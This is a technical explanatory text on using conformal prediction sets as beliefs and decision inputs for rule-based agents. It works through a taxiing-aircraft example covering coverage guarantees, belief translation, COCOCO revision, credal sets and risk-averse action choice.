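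Other methods guarantee less than full coverage of each class. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) sets each class's threshold between the shared one and the class's own, which keeps only the marginal guarantee. One of its image datasets has 8,142 classes, so calibrating each class separately with even 19 images would take 154,698 images. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* guarantees the unweighted average of the classes' coverage rates. For 15 states, an average of 95% would allow one state to have only 25% coverage if the other 14 had 100%. That is a poor guarantee if the state with low coverage is the one at the edge of the taxiway, and 15 states are few enough to calibrate separately.

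Whether label-conditional coverage protects a rule depends on the rule's guard. Suppose again that a hazard appears in 2% of frames, and that coverage is 95% for hazardous and safe frames separately. A rule that moves forward only when the hazard is absent from the set fires wrongly in at most 5% of hazardous frames, or 0.1% of all frames. A rule that fires only when the set is {hazard} is much less reliable. It could fire wrongly in 5% of safe frames, or 4.9% of all frames, and it can fire correctly in at most 2% of all frames. Even if it caught every hazard, 71% of its firings could be false. This may be acceptable if the rule only stops the aircraft.

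### Calibrating by lighting or location

Errors can also depend on conditions unrelated to the aircraft's state, such as lighting. Engineers can group the calibration images by lighting and compute a threshold for each group. The agent then uses the threshold for the current lighting. A proof about the aircraft's path can similarly use different error bounds in different regions.

The agent must identify the group without knowing the true state, for example from a clock or a light sensor. Each group needs the same minimum number of images as a state does. Separate thresholds for 15 states in both bright and dark conditions need at least 570 images for α = 0.05 and 2,970 for α = 0.01. Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles these numbers.

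That growth comes from splitting the data into groups that don't overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups, such as "dark" and "near an intersection", and use all the calibration data together. They replace the single threshold with a function of the image:

g(x) = sum of β_G over all the groups G that contain x

The method estimates each β_G by quantile regression, which minimizes a total penalty over the scores. The penalty for a score S is (1−α)(S−g(x)) if S is above the threshold g(x) and α(g(x)−S) if it is below. At the minimum, slightly raising or lowering any β_G cannot reduce the total penalty. Therefore, apart from scores exactly at the threshold, a fraction α of the scores in every group lie above it.

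To cover a new image, the regression must treat it like the calibration images. For each candidate label, the method therefore adds the new image with that label's score, repeats the fit, and keeps the label if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. Leaving out the new image is simpler but less reliable. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably below its coverage target when the model had 5 to 10% as many terms as there were calibration examples.

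For independent draws, coverage in every group is at least 1−α. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × Pr(group))

With four groups and 1,000 calibration images, the limits on coverage for a group that makes up 10% of frames are 95% and about 99%. For a group that makes up 2% of frames, the upper limit exceeds 100%. The lower limit still holds, but the sets for that group may be much larger than necessary.

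The same method can protect more than groups. Gibbs and colleagues describe a range of guarantees in terms of weighting functions f:

E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] = 0 for every f in a chosen family

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set C(X) contains the true value Y and 0 otherwise. A family containing only constant functions gives marginal coverage, and functions that equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside it give coverage by group. A family containing every function would require coverage at every input, which is impossible to guarantee with useful prediction sets. For very rich families, the method no longer reaches the target coverage exactly, but it can estimate how far coverage will deviate from it.

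These functions depend on the image, not the true state, so the method doesn't provide label-conditional coverage by itself. A designer who wants both kinds of coverage can run the regression separately on each state's calibration images, which requires more data and more computation for each frame.

### Starting from the most dangerous guard

The designer should choose the guarantee by starting with the guard whose false firing would do the most harm. For the taxiing aircraft, this is plausibly the guard for turning right, if it fires when the aircraft is at the far right of the taxiway. If this guard requires that the prediction set contain no far-right state, it can fire wrongly there only when the set misses the true state, so the designer should choose label-conditional coverage. With α = 0.01 for the far-right states, the guard fires wrongly in at most 1% of the frames in which the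 aircraft is at the far right. If those are 2% of all frames, that is at most one frame in 5,000.

Each state has its own threshold, so α can differ between states. With α = 0.01 for the six far-left and far-right states and α = 0.05 for the other nine, calibration requires at least 6 × 99 + 9 × 19 = 765 images, about half the 1,485 needed to use α = 0.01 for all 15.

If the most dangerous guard instead requires a single-member set, label-conditional coverage isn't enough, and the designer should calibrate on the cases the guard accepts or directly measure how often the guard fires falsely. If accidents are most likely in known conditions, such as dim light, the coverage guarantee for the dangerous states should hold separately in those conditions.

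The less harmful guards may need no further calibration. Coverage of at least 95% in every state implies at least 95% overall, so the firing bound still applies to them. For example, if a rule slows the aircraft on half of all frames, at most 10% of its firings would be based on a set that omits the true state, and those firings would only delay the aircraft.

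## Turning prediction sets into beliefs that rules can use

A guard tests statements such as "the aircraft is on the centreline", but a prediction set is a list of states, so the agent checks each statement φ against every state in the set. It believes φ if φ is true in all of them, treats φ as possible if φ is true in at least one, and believes not-φ if φ is true in none. The table applies this translation to the set {centre, right}.

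| Statement in the guard | True for "centre"? | True for "right"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is not left of the line | yes | yes | believed |
| The aircraft is on the centreline | yes | no | possible, but not believed |
| The aircraft is at the far right | no | no | the agent believes the opposite |

A rule that permits a risky action should require the agent to believe that the rule's condition is true, while a rule that makes the agent more careful should require only that the condition is possible. For example, if the aircraft may speed up only when it believes that it is on the centreline, it stays slow when the prediction set is {centre, right}.

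Coverage limits the errors of both kinds of rule. The agent can believe something false, or treat something true as impossible, only when the set misses the true state. Therefore, for any statement φ:

Pr(agent believes φ) − α ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(agent treats φ as possible) + α

The statistician Arthur Dempster defined a similar pair of bounds in the 1960s (recounted in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* by Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025). His lower probability of an event is the chance that a random set lies entirely inside the event, and his upper probability is the chance that the set overlaps the event.

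### When "not believed" passes for "false"

Many agent languages follow a convention from the programming language Prolog called negation as failure, in which "not φ" holds whenever the program cannot prove φ. This works for a complete timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. It also works when perception reports exactly one position, because all the other positions are then false.

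The same convention is dangerous with prediction sets. Suppose the set is {right, far right}, and a rule permits a right turn if the aircraft is "not at the far right". The agent doesn't believe the aircraft is at the far right, so the rule permits the turn, and the aircraft may leave the taxiway. The set contained the true state, so this error doesn't count towards α, and a stricter coverage level might not prevent it.

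The guard should instead require the agent to believe the negation, which the agent does only if no member of the set is at the far right. A designer who adds prediction sets to an existing program needs to check every negated guard for this mistake.

### The empty set

A statement about "every member" of an empty set is automatically true, because there is no member for which it could be false. In Python, for example, `all([])` returns True and `any([])` returns False. An agent with an empty set therefore believes that it is at the far left, that it is at the far right, and that it is at neither. Every guard that requires belief holds, so all the risky actions become available. Every guard that requires only possibility fails, so the cautious rules don't fire.

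The program must check for an empty set before it translates anything. It can simply replace an empty set with all 15 states. The agent then believes only what is true in every state, so its permissions lapse and its cautious rules fire. The program must repeat this check after any step that removes states.

### Why one set makes all the beliefs true together

Guards often combine several beliefs, and rules derive new beliefs from old ones. One might expect the chance of error to grow with each belief, but it doesn't if they all come from the same set. The proof is short:

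1. Suppose the set contains the true state.
2. If the agent believes φ, then φ is true in every member of the set, including the true state. So φ is true.
3. The same argument applies to every other belief, so they are all true together.
4. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1−α, so all the beliefs are true together with at least that probability.

The agent can draw logical consequences from its beliefs without allowing for any more error. If its beliefs together imply ψ, then ψ is true in every member of the prediction set, so the agent already believes it. Over 15 states there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 distinct statements, each true in a different group of states. An agent with a two-member set believes the 2¹³ = 8,192 statements that are true in both members. With 95% coverage, all 8,192 are true together at least 95% of the time.

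Coverage is an average, so a particular belief may be false in more than 5% of the cases where the agent holds it.

### Separate sets for separate attributes

The proof relies on a single set of complete states. Suppose instead that three networks report the aircraft's position, its heading and whether a vehicle is ahead, each with a 95% prediction set. Each set can miss in 5% of cases, and the misses may fall on different images, so the guarantee that all three are right is only

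1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* that, in general, the miscoverage levels of separate sets add up. With 20 attributes at 95% each, the joint guarantee falls to zero. Restoring a 95% joint guarantee for three attributes means using α = 0.05/3 for each, which needs at least 59 calibration examples instead of 19 and produces larger sets.

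If every calibration image has labels for all the attributes, engineers can avoid splitting α by giving each image its largest attribute score and calibrating one threshold for all the attributes. *Quasar* (2025), a programming language for code written by AI agents, takes a similar approach. When a program queries other models, each answer is a prediction set, and one scaling factor, chosen on calibration data, adjusts all the thresholds.

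Even with a joint threshold, separate sets lose information about which values go together. Suppose the aircraft is either on the centreline pointing straight or to the right of it pointing left. The steering table prescribes going straight in both states, so the agent can believe that going straight is correct. The separate sets would be {centre, right} and {straight, left}, which allow four combinations. The two extra combinations call for a right turn and a left turn, so the agent could no longer hold that belief.

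*Semiparametric conformal prediction* (2025) addresses a related problem with several numerical targets. Park and Cho estimate the joint distribution of the scores so that the set accounts for errors that tend to occur together.

For the taxiing aircraft, a network with 15 outputs can supply a joint set directly. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there would be more than a million states, too many to check for every image. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) shows that a program can still list the states in the set efficiently if the score is one minus the state's probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/t states can have a probability of t or more. With the earlier threshold of 0.12, no set could have more than eight members.

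### The lottery paradox

Accepting every statement whose probability exceeds some high threshold would be a simpler way to form beliefs, but it can lead to contradictions, a problem the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every statement that is at least 99% probable must accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery.

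Kyburg kept each belief but refused to combine them. A rule-based agent can hardly do the same, because its guards combine beliefs all the time. Under the "every member" translation, the agent can combine its beliefs, but high probability is no longer enough for belief. If the set is {centre, right} and the network gives "right" a probability of only 13%, the agent still doesn't believe "not right". Its beliefs never contradict each other as long as the set has at least one member, because they are all true in that member.

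The paradox can still occur in conformal prediction when the prediction set is empty. In thick fog, a network might give each of the 15 states a probability of 1/15, or about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.12, the procedure excludes every state, just as Kyburg's reasoner rules out every ticket. Calibration limits how often this happens, because an empty set counts as a miss, but only the explicit check prevents the contradiction. A milder form of the paradox occurs with separate sets for many attributes. The beliefs needn't contradict each other, but they may be very unlikely to all be true.

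### Removing states that break a rule

General knowledge about the world can make a prediction set smaller. Suppose hold lines appear only at intersections, and perception reports whether the aircraft is at an intersection and whether a hold line is visible. If the set includes "hold line, no intersection", the agent can delete that state. Ledaguenel and colleagues call this semantic filtering.

Filtering does not reduce coverage if the rule has no exceptions, because the true state always satisfies the rule and filtering never removes it. If a fraction ε of true states break the rule, coverage is at least 1−α−ε. A temporary hold line painted for construction work would be such an exception. These exceptions tend to cluster, so an airport under repair could have coverage far below the average.

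Ledaguenel and colleagues also propose semantic conditioning, which applies the rule before calibration. It sets the probability of forbidden states to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. If the outputs were 0.30 for "hold line, intersection", 0.50 for "hold line, no intersection" and 0.20 for "neither", and the rule forbids the second state, the first and last become 0.60 and 0.40. The engineers then calibrate a threshold for the new probabilities.

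Conditioning is safer if the rule might be wrong. Exceptions to the rule in the calibration set get the highest possible score, and the ordinary coverage proof still applies as long as exceptions are equally common among new images. The disadvantage is that rescaling requires computing the total probability of all permitted states, which is intractable for some rules but manageable when the rule compiles into a compact logical circuit.

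### Running a program on sets

Rules can also compute new facts from perceptions that are sets. In an example from *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four handwritten digits have the prediction sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. A program that counts the digits greater than 5 returns 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8, so its result is the set {2, 3}.

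The reasoning also works backwards. Suppose a program counts the digits below 4, and a user confirms that the answer is 2. The first digit is below 4 and the third and fourth can't be, so the second must also be below 4, which leaves only 0.

Barnaby and colleagues use conformal prediction sets to work out from a few examples which program a user has in mind. Earlier methods discard the right program when the network makes a wrong prediction about an image. Their tool, SmartLabel, found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks after about five questions per task, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%.

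The difficulty is the number of combinations, since five images with four candidates each already give 1,024. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) deals with this by using abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets rather than on individual values. For example, an interval from 0 to 8 can stand for {0, 8}. The description may include extra values but never omits an original one, so the program's output set contains the right answer whenever each input set contains its true value. Extra values leave an agent with fewer beliefs, but not with more false ones.

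If the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues also calibrate intermediate results to remove some of the extra values. In their tests on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the output sets met the coverage target and were reasonably sized.

### COCOCO

Sometimes the agent has prediction sets both for the basic facts and for a conclusion that follows from them. Bortolotti and colleagues developed COCOCO (short for conformality, consistency and conciseness) to make these sets agree. They call the basic facts concepts and the conclusion a label.

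On the taxiway, the concepts could be position and heading, and the label could be the aircraft's movement relative to the centreline: approaching, parallel or moving away. Suppose the concept set has two members, "centre, pointing left" and "right, pointing left". These call for different actions, and confusing them caused the wrong turn in the opening example. A second network, which compares successive images, gives the label set {approaching, parallel}. COCOCO then works as follows:

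1. **Deduction:** find every label that some member of the concept set implies. "Centre, pointing left" implies moving away, and "right, pointing left" implies approaching.
2. **Abduction:** find every combination of concepts that would imply some label in the label set. "Right, pointing left" is one of these, but "centre, pointing left" is not.
3. **Revision:** keep only the labels that deduction produced and only the concepts that abduction produced. The label set becomes {approaching}, and the concept set becomes {right, pointing left}.

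The agent now believes that it is right of the line and pointing left, and the conflict between the two actions has gone.

One revision is enough to make the two sets consistent. It keeps a combination of concepts only if that combination implies a label in the label set, and it keeps a label only if one of those combinations implies it. A second pass would therefore remove nothing. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the result is the largest consistent pair of sets inside the original pair, so the revision removes no more than consistency requires.

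If the label set had been {parallel}, revision would have emptied both sets. If the knowledge is correct, that can happen only when at least one of the original sets omitted the true value. The agent should treat the empty sets as a sign of a fault, not as beliefs.

#### The coverage bound and wrong knowledge

The concept set has miscoverage level β and the label set has miscoverage level α. If the knowledge is correct, revision keeps the truth whenever both sets contain it. The probability that at least one set misses the truth is at most α+β, so each revised set has coverage of at least 1−α−β. The sum α+β double-counts cases in which both sets miss, so the full bound adds their probability back. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this correction at no more than 0.08 in their data sets.

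Pruning one uncertain set with another lowers coverage, unlike filtering with a rule that is certain. A designer who wants 95% coverage after revision could choose α = β = 0.025, which makes both sets larger before pruning.

Incomplete or wrong knowledge weakens the bound. Let δ be the probability that deduction produces the true label, given that the concept set contains the true concepts. Leaving out the correction, the coverage of the revised label set is at least

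(1−β)δ − α

A similar bound holds for concepts, with the success rate of abduction in place of δ. RIVAL-10, an image data set with ten classes, lists the same visual attributes for dogs as for horses, and for cars as for trucks. This makes δ = 0.8, and with α = β = 0.1 the bound is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. Actual coverage was 0.89, well above the bound, but the bound is still the only guarantee available to an engineer who knows that the rules are incomplete.

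#### Results

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on eight image and text data sets. They compared it with the strongest strategy proposed by Ramalingam and colleagues, which revises the label set as COCOCO does but leaves the concept set unchanged. In the taxiway example, that strategy would reduce the label set to {approaching} but keep both positions, which is a serious drawback for an agent whose guards test the position.

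The table shows results for four data sets, with a target of 90% for each original set. The label sets are the same under both methods.

| Data set | Concept set size: labels revised only | Concept set size: COCOCO | Concept coverage: labels revised only | Concept coverage: COCOCO | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.30 | 2.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RIVAL-10 images | 6.33 | 5.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
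| Restaurant reviews | 75.06 | 53.49 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 100.00 | 12.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When only the labels were revised, about 8% to 94% of the concept combinations agreed with the label set, depending on the data set. With COCOCO, all of them agreed. Running time was at most 1.5 times that of the original models.

Some of the reduction in size reflects lower coverage. Smaller sets with 83% coverage are not clearly better than larger ones with 91%, and a fairer test would calibrate both methods to the same final coverage. But lower coverage can hardly explain the fall from 100 to 12 on the handwritten digits.

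That data set encourages reasoning shortcuts, in which a network trained only on final answers learns the wrong concepts but still gets many answers right. Here the task was to add two digits, and the network was so unreliable at identifying them that the 90% concept set contained all 100 possible pairs. COCOCO's reduction therefore came entirely from the predicted sum. An agent with this fault could get good conclusions from its rules while its beliefs about position and heading were mostly guesses, although the large concept sets at least make the problem visible.

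#### Sets of a chosen size

COCOCO also has a version that uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose average is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a procedure that excludes a candidate only when its e-value reaches 1/α has coverage of at least 1−α. With n calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and a candidate's score s, COCOCO uses

E = (n+1)s / (s₁ + … + sₙ + s)

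The procedure divides the candidate's score by the average of all n+1 scores. At α = 0.05, it excludes the candidate only if the result is at least 20. If the average were 0.2, exclusion would require a score of at least 4, so a score that can't exceed 1, such as one minus the softmax output, would never exclude anything. COCOCO uses the negative logarithm of the probability, which has no upper limit.

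The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so β need not be split among the concepts. But if only one of k concepts looks implausible and the others have e-values near zero, its e-value must reach about k/β before the procedure excludes the combination. This is the same threshold that splitting β equally among k separate e-values would set.

A clearer advantage is that engineers can choose the size of the sets, and the method then computes the miscoverage levels. For the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two labels and five concept combinations. The label sets averaged 1.80 members with measured coverage of 0.91, and the concept sets averaged 3.57 members with measured coverage of 0.89. The guarantees for the original sets averaged 0.82 for labels and 0.77 for concepts. After revision the two miss rates add up, which lowers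 the guarantee to 0.59 before the correction for joint misses.

*COLEP* also combines conformal prediction with logic. It connects concept-learning networks to a reasoning component that encodes knowledge, and is designed to preserve coverage when an adversary slightly alters the input.

### The case against treating a prediction set as a belief

People usually update their beliefs when they learn something new and combine them with other beliefs. Datta and colleagues argue that a conformal set can't generally support this. In their view, it certifies that a procedure is right often enough, but it is not a state of belief, which would consist of probabilities that all come from one consistent model. An agent could revise those probabilities as evidence arrives and use them to compare decisions.

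One of their arguments is that a prediction set depends on things that should be irrelevant to the case at hand. In their example, Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1+x, where x lies between 0 and 1. If x is spread evenly over that range in a large calibration sample, the 95% interval for Y is about ±3.05. If low values of x are more common, following a Beta(2, 5) distribution, the interval is about ±2.55. The interval for a given x therefore changes even though the relationship between x and Y does not. Similarly, the agent's beliefs about a dim image can depend on how many other dim images the engineers used for calibration. Separate thresholds for bright and dim conditions reduce this dependence, and Datta and colleagues recommend such grouping.

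Another argument concerns sequences of predictions. A natural way to turn conformal predictions of a number into probabilities is to treat every gap between past observations as equally likely to contain the next one. After two observations, the third has a one-third chance each of falling below both, between them or above both. Using a theorem by David Lane and William Sudderth, Datta and colleagues show that no single exchangeable probability model of the standard kind gives these probabilities after every number of observations. Someone who used these probabilities to bet could accept a series of bets that each look favourable but are certain to lose overall.

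Datta and colleagues acknowledge that this result applies to the added probabilities, not to the sets themselves. An agent that only checks whether a statement is true in every member of a set never assigns such probabilities, so the result doesn't undermine its guards. They also show that reducing data to ranks, as conformal prediction does, generally discards information that would improve some decisions, which is a reason to give the agent more than a set when it has to compare risks.

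For a rule-based agent, the more immediate danger comes from updating its beliefs. Suppose that for one kind of image the aircraft is on the centreline 80% of the time, to the right 15% and at the far right 5%, and the perception system outputs {centre, right}. A reliable second sensor then rules out the centreline, so the agent prunes the set to {right}. The probability that the aircraft is to the right is then 0.15/0.20 = 75%, which leaves a 25% probability that it is at the far right, a position the pruned set excludes.

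The pruned set still meets the coverage guarantee because it is right for 95% of all images of this kind, including those where the sensor confirms the centreline. But the misses are now concentrated in cases where the sensor rules out the centreline, so an agent that keeps attaching "95%" to its beliefs after each new piece of evidence can become badly overconfident.

### The reply from imprecise probability

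Datta and colleagues also allow a belief to be a credal set, which is a collection of probability distributions consistent with the evidence, rather than a single distribution. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) shows how to build a credal set from conformal p-values and proves that it yields the ordinary prediction set, with the same coverage guarantee.

Suppose the p-values are 0.01 for far left, 0.20 for left, 1.00 for centre, 0.40 for right and 0.03 for far right. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each group of positions a probability no higher than the largest p-value in that group. The two outer positions therefore have a combined probability of at most 0.03, so every distribution in the set gives {left, centre, right} a probability of at least 0.97. This supports the "every member" translation, because the agent believes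 φ only if every distribution in the set gives φ a probability of at least 0.95. The construction needs at least one label with a p-value of 1. Otherwise the total probability of all the labels would have to be below 1, which is impossible.

Credal sets also have an update rule, which is to revise every distribution in the set. If the second sensor again rules out the centreline, a permitted distribution that gave the centreline 0.97 and the far right 0.03 now makes the far right certain, while other distributions make it impossible. The agent can therefore no longer conclude anything about whether it is at the far right. This result is consistent and avoids the overconfidence of reporting {left, right} at 95%, but it gives the decision layer very little to act on.

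The credal set may also not contain the true distribution for a particular image, because the underlying guarantee is still an average over images. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) offers a stronger guarantee, that its sets contain the true distribution with high probability, but it learns from cases labelled with a whole distribution, such as the votes of several annotators. Extending it to data with one label per case remains future work, so the method doesn't yet suit taxiway images, which each have a single true position.

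These replies justify using a prediction set to test guards on the current observation and drawing logical conclusions from the set. The agent can also prune the set with facts that are always true, or with another prediction set if it adds the two sets' miscoverage levels. None of this justifies treating {centre, right} as a 50–50 chance, or updating the 95% as if it were the probability of a particular belief. For those purposes, Datta and colleagues recommend keeping a separate probability model and using conformal prediction as a final check. On the taxiway, the model could track the probabilities of all 15 states, and the agent could apply a calibrated threshold to them just before the rules fire.

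An entry in the belief store normally stays there until something removes it. If the agent adds the beliefs from each new image without deleting the old ones, a single guard may combine beliefs from several prediction sets, and the proof that all the beliefs are true together no longer applies. The program should therefore replace all the beliefs from the previous set whenever a new set arrives, unless a separate argument justifies carrying them from one time step to the next.

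## Choosing an action when several states remain possible

Suppose the aircraft's nose points straight ahead and the prediction set for its position is {centre, right}. Under the steering table, the aircraft should go straight if it is in the centre and turn left if it is on the right. The agent doesn't believe that the aircraft is in the centre or that it is on the right, so neither rule can fire and the agent needs another way to choose.

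The decision layer can permit an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the prediction set. Scarbro and colleagues base their shield on this rule. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, any permitted action is acceptable in that state. The probability of taking an unacceptable action is therefore at most α.

The other basic rule, max-min, requires a number for each action in each state, called the action's utility or payoff in that state. The agent finds each action's worst payoff across the states in the set and picks the action whose worst payoff is highest.

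| Action | Payoff at centre | Payoff at right | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Stop | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Max-min picks the left turn. The all-members rule permits only that turn if "acceptable" means a payoff of at least 22. If any action passes a given cut-off, the max-min action does too, because no other action has a higher worst payoff. The all-members rule is easier to justify because it needs only a yes or no for each action in each state. It also lets the agent choose among the permitted actions according to its goals.

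### What max-min guarantees

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, describe the guarantee with a utility certificate, a payoff ν(x) that the agent can promise for each image x. If a(X) is the chosen action and Y the true state, the promise must satisfy

Pr( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1−α

With max-min, the certificate is the chosen action's worst payoff over the set, which is 24 in the example. When the set contains the true state, the actual payoff is at least that high, so ordinary coverage is enough to prove the inequality.

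They also prove that for α below 0.5, no other way of choosing actions from the sets has a better worst case when the agent knows only marginal coverage. In the proof, an adversary picks the distribution of the data. The adversary can show the same image every time and make the true state whichever member of its set is worst for the chosen action. Coverage is then 100%, which meets the coverage requirement, and the agent gets exactly the worst payoff over the set. Max-min makes that payoff as high as possible. Other policies can tie with it, because the worst case depends only on the single worst image, and a policy could do slightly worse than max-min on the rest.

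Another of their theorems shows that an agent seeking the highest average certificate loses nothing by working from prediction sets, provided they are the right sets. Given any policy and any valid certificate, let the set for each image contain every state in which the policy's action yields a payoff of at least the certificate. This set contains the true state exactly when the actual payoff reaches the certificate, so its coverage is at least 1−α, and max-min over it guarantees at least as much as the original policy. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves the same for a single observation with known probabilities, and contrasts this agent with one that maximizes its average payoff, which needs the probability of every state.

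These results assume that the action doesn't affect the state. That is true of the aircraft's present position but not of its position after a turn. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the certificate to outcomes that depend on the action by using one prediction set per action.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

The right sets depend on the payoffs. Kiyani and colleagues' method for building them, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), works as follows:

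1. For each coverage level t, use the network's probabilities to find the highest payoff that each action reaches with probability at least t. Call the best of these payoffs θ(t).
2. Choose the t that maximizes θ(t) + βt. The number β is a reward for coverage and is the same for every image.
3. Put into the set every state in which the action chosen in this way pays at least θ(t).
4. Use the smallest β for which the sets contain the truth in at least a fraction 1−α of the calibration examples. To keep the guarantee exact, repeat this for each candidate label with the new image added to the data, and keep the candidate if its own set contains it.

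Suppose only "centre" and "right" are possible and β is 50. For a bright image with a 95% probability of "centre", going straight reaches 30 with probability 0.95, for a score of 30 + 50 × 0.95 = 77.5. Turning left reaches 24 with certainty, for a score of 24 + 50 = 74. The set is {centre}, so the aircraft goes straight. For a dim image with a 60% probability of "centre", going straight scores 60 and turning left still scores 74, so the set is {centre, right} and the aircraft turns left.

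RAC's sets are less suitable as beliefs. Apart from the correction in step 4, they leave out exactly the states in which the chosen action's payoff is below the certificate, whereas an ordinary set's misses may be harmless. A guard that uses a RAC set as an estimate of the aircraft's position will therefore be wrong in the states where the action does badly. Lowering α can also remove states from a set, because a stricter level may change the action. A designer could keep ordinary sets for the guards and use RAC only to choose among the permitted actions, but the two miscoverage levels would then add up.

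### The X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four possible conditions. They used 70% of the images to train a neural network, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They drew up the payoffs with help from an AI system:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
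| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

At every α, RAC had a higher average certificate than max-min did with any of three other scores, including one minus the softmax output and the cumulative score. An agent that maximized its expected payoff using calibrated probabilities took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, RAC took no action in fewer than 10%, and its average payoff was less than 5% below that agent's.

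Some of this difference comes from the mild penalty for leaving COVID-19 untreated rather than from the use of sets. If a patient is either normal or has COVID-19, taking no action has the highest expected payoff whenever "normal" is more than 57% likely. If the payoff for leaving COVID-19 untreated were −100 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to about 95%.

In a second test, the agent decided whether to recommend films. The payoff was the viewer's rating minus 3 for a recommendation and 0 for no recommendation. With α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films rated 1 or 2 than the expected-payoff agent, but its average payoff was 15% lower.

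With the X-ray payoffs, max-min prescribes more tests for every set of two or more conditions, and quarantine only when the set is exactly {COVID-19}. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, repeated the experiment at α = 0.05 and found that RAC never chose quarantine. Its sets contained 3.25 of the four conditions on average, so at least three-quarters of the patients were sent for tests.

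A certificate averaged over all decisions can hide one action that usually goes wrong, just as marginal coverage can hide a rule that usually fires falsely. To address this, Zhu and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each action, so that coverage is at least 1−α among the cases in which the agent takes that action. Changing a threshold also changes which cases lead to which action, so the method has to fit all the thresholds together. On the X-rays, its sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.37 conditions, and it chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients. For a rule-based agent, a guarantee for each action is more useful than RAC's average guarantee because it holds even for the most dangerous action.

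### When calibrated probabilities serve better

The set {centre, right} doesn't show which position is more likely. If the probability of "centre" is 0.95, the expected payoffs are:

- go straight: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 0 = 28.5
- turn left: 0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 28 = 24.2
- stop: 21

An agent that maximizes its expected payoff goes straight here, and would do so whenever "centre" is more than about 82% likely. A max-min agent turns left regardless of the probabilities, which lowers the average payoff by 4.3 per image. If the outcome scored 0 is only a short delay, the aircraft gains little from this caution. If that outcome is leaving the taxiway, its payoff should have been set far below 0, and the expected-payoff agent would then turn left too.

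Probabilities therefore work better when the agent makes many similar decisions, can recover from a bad one, and has calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, among all the images for which the network reports the same probabilities, each state occurs as often as reported. Kiyani and colleagues recall a standard result that acting as if calibrated forecasts were true gives a higher average payoff than any other way of using them. Without calibration, this advantage can disappear. If "centre" is right for only 60% of the images where the network gives it a probability of 0.95, the average payoff is 18 for going straight and 25.6 for turning left.

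Calibration is also harder to achieve than coverage. According to Hullman and colleagues, the number of examples needed for calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes, whereas a single conformal threshold at 95% coverage needs only 19. Calibration doesn't ensure informative forecasts either. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports each state's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated.

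A certificate also doesn't reflect how bad the outcome is when the guarantee fails. In the bright image, going straight has a certificate of 30 because it yields 30 with a probability of 95%, and the certificate would still be 30 if the other 5% ended in a crash. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by using the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. By that measure, going straight scores 0 and turning left scores 24.

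Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the prediction set but add a penalty for what lies outside it. They ask how low the expected payoff could be if the set has coverage of at least 1−α for the image at hand. When an action's worst payoff outside the set is lower than its worst payoff inside, the answer is

(1−α) × (worst payoff inside the set) + α × (worst payoff outside the set)

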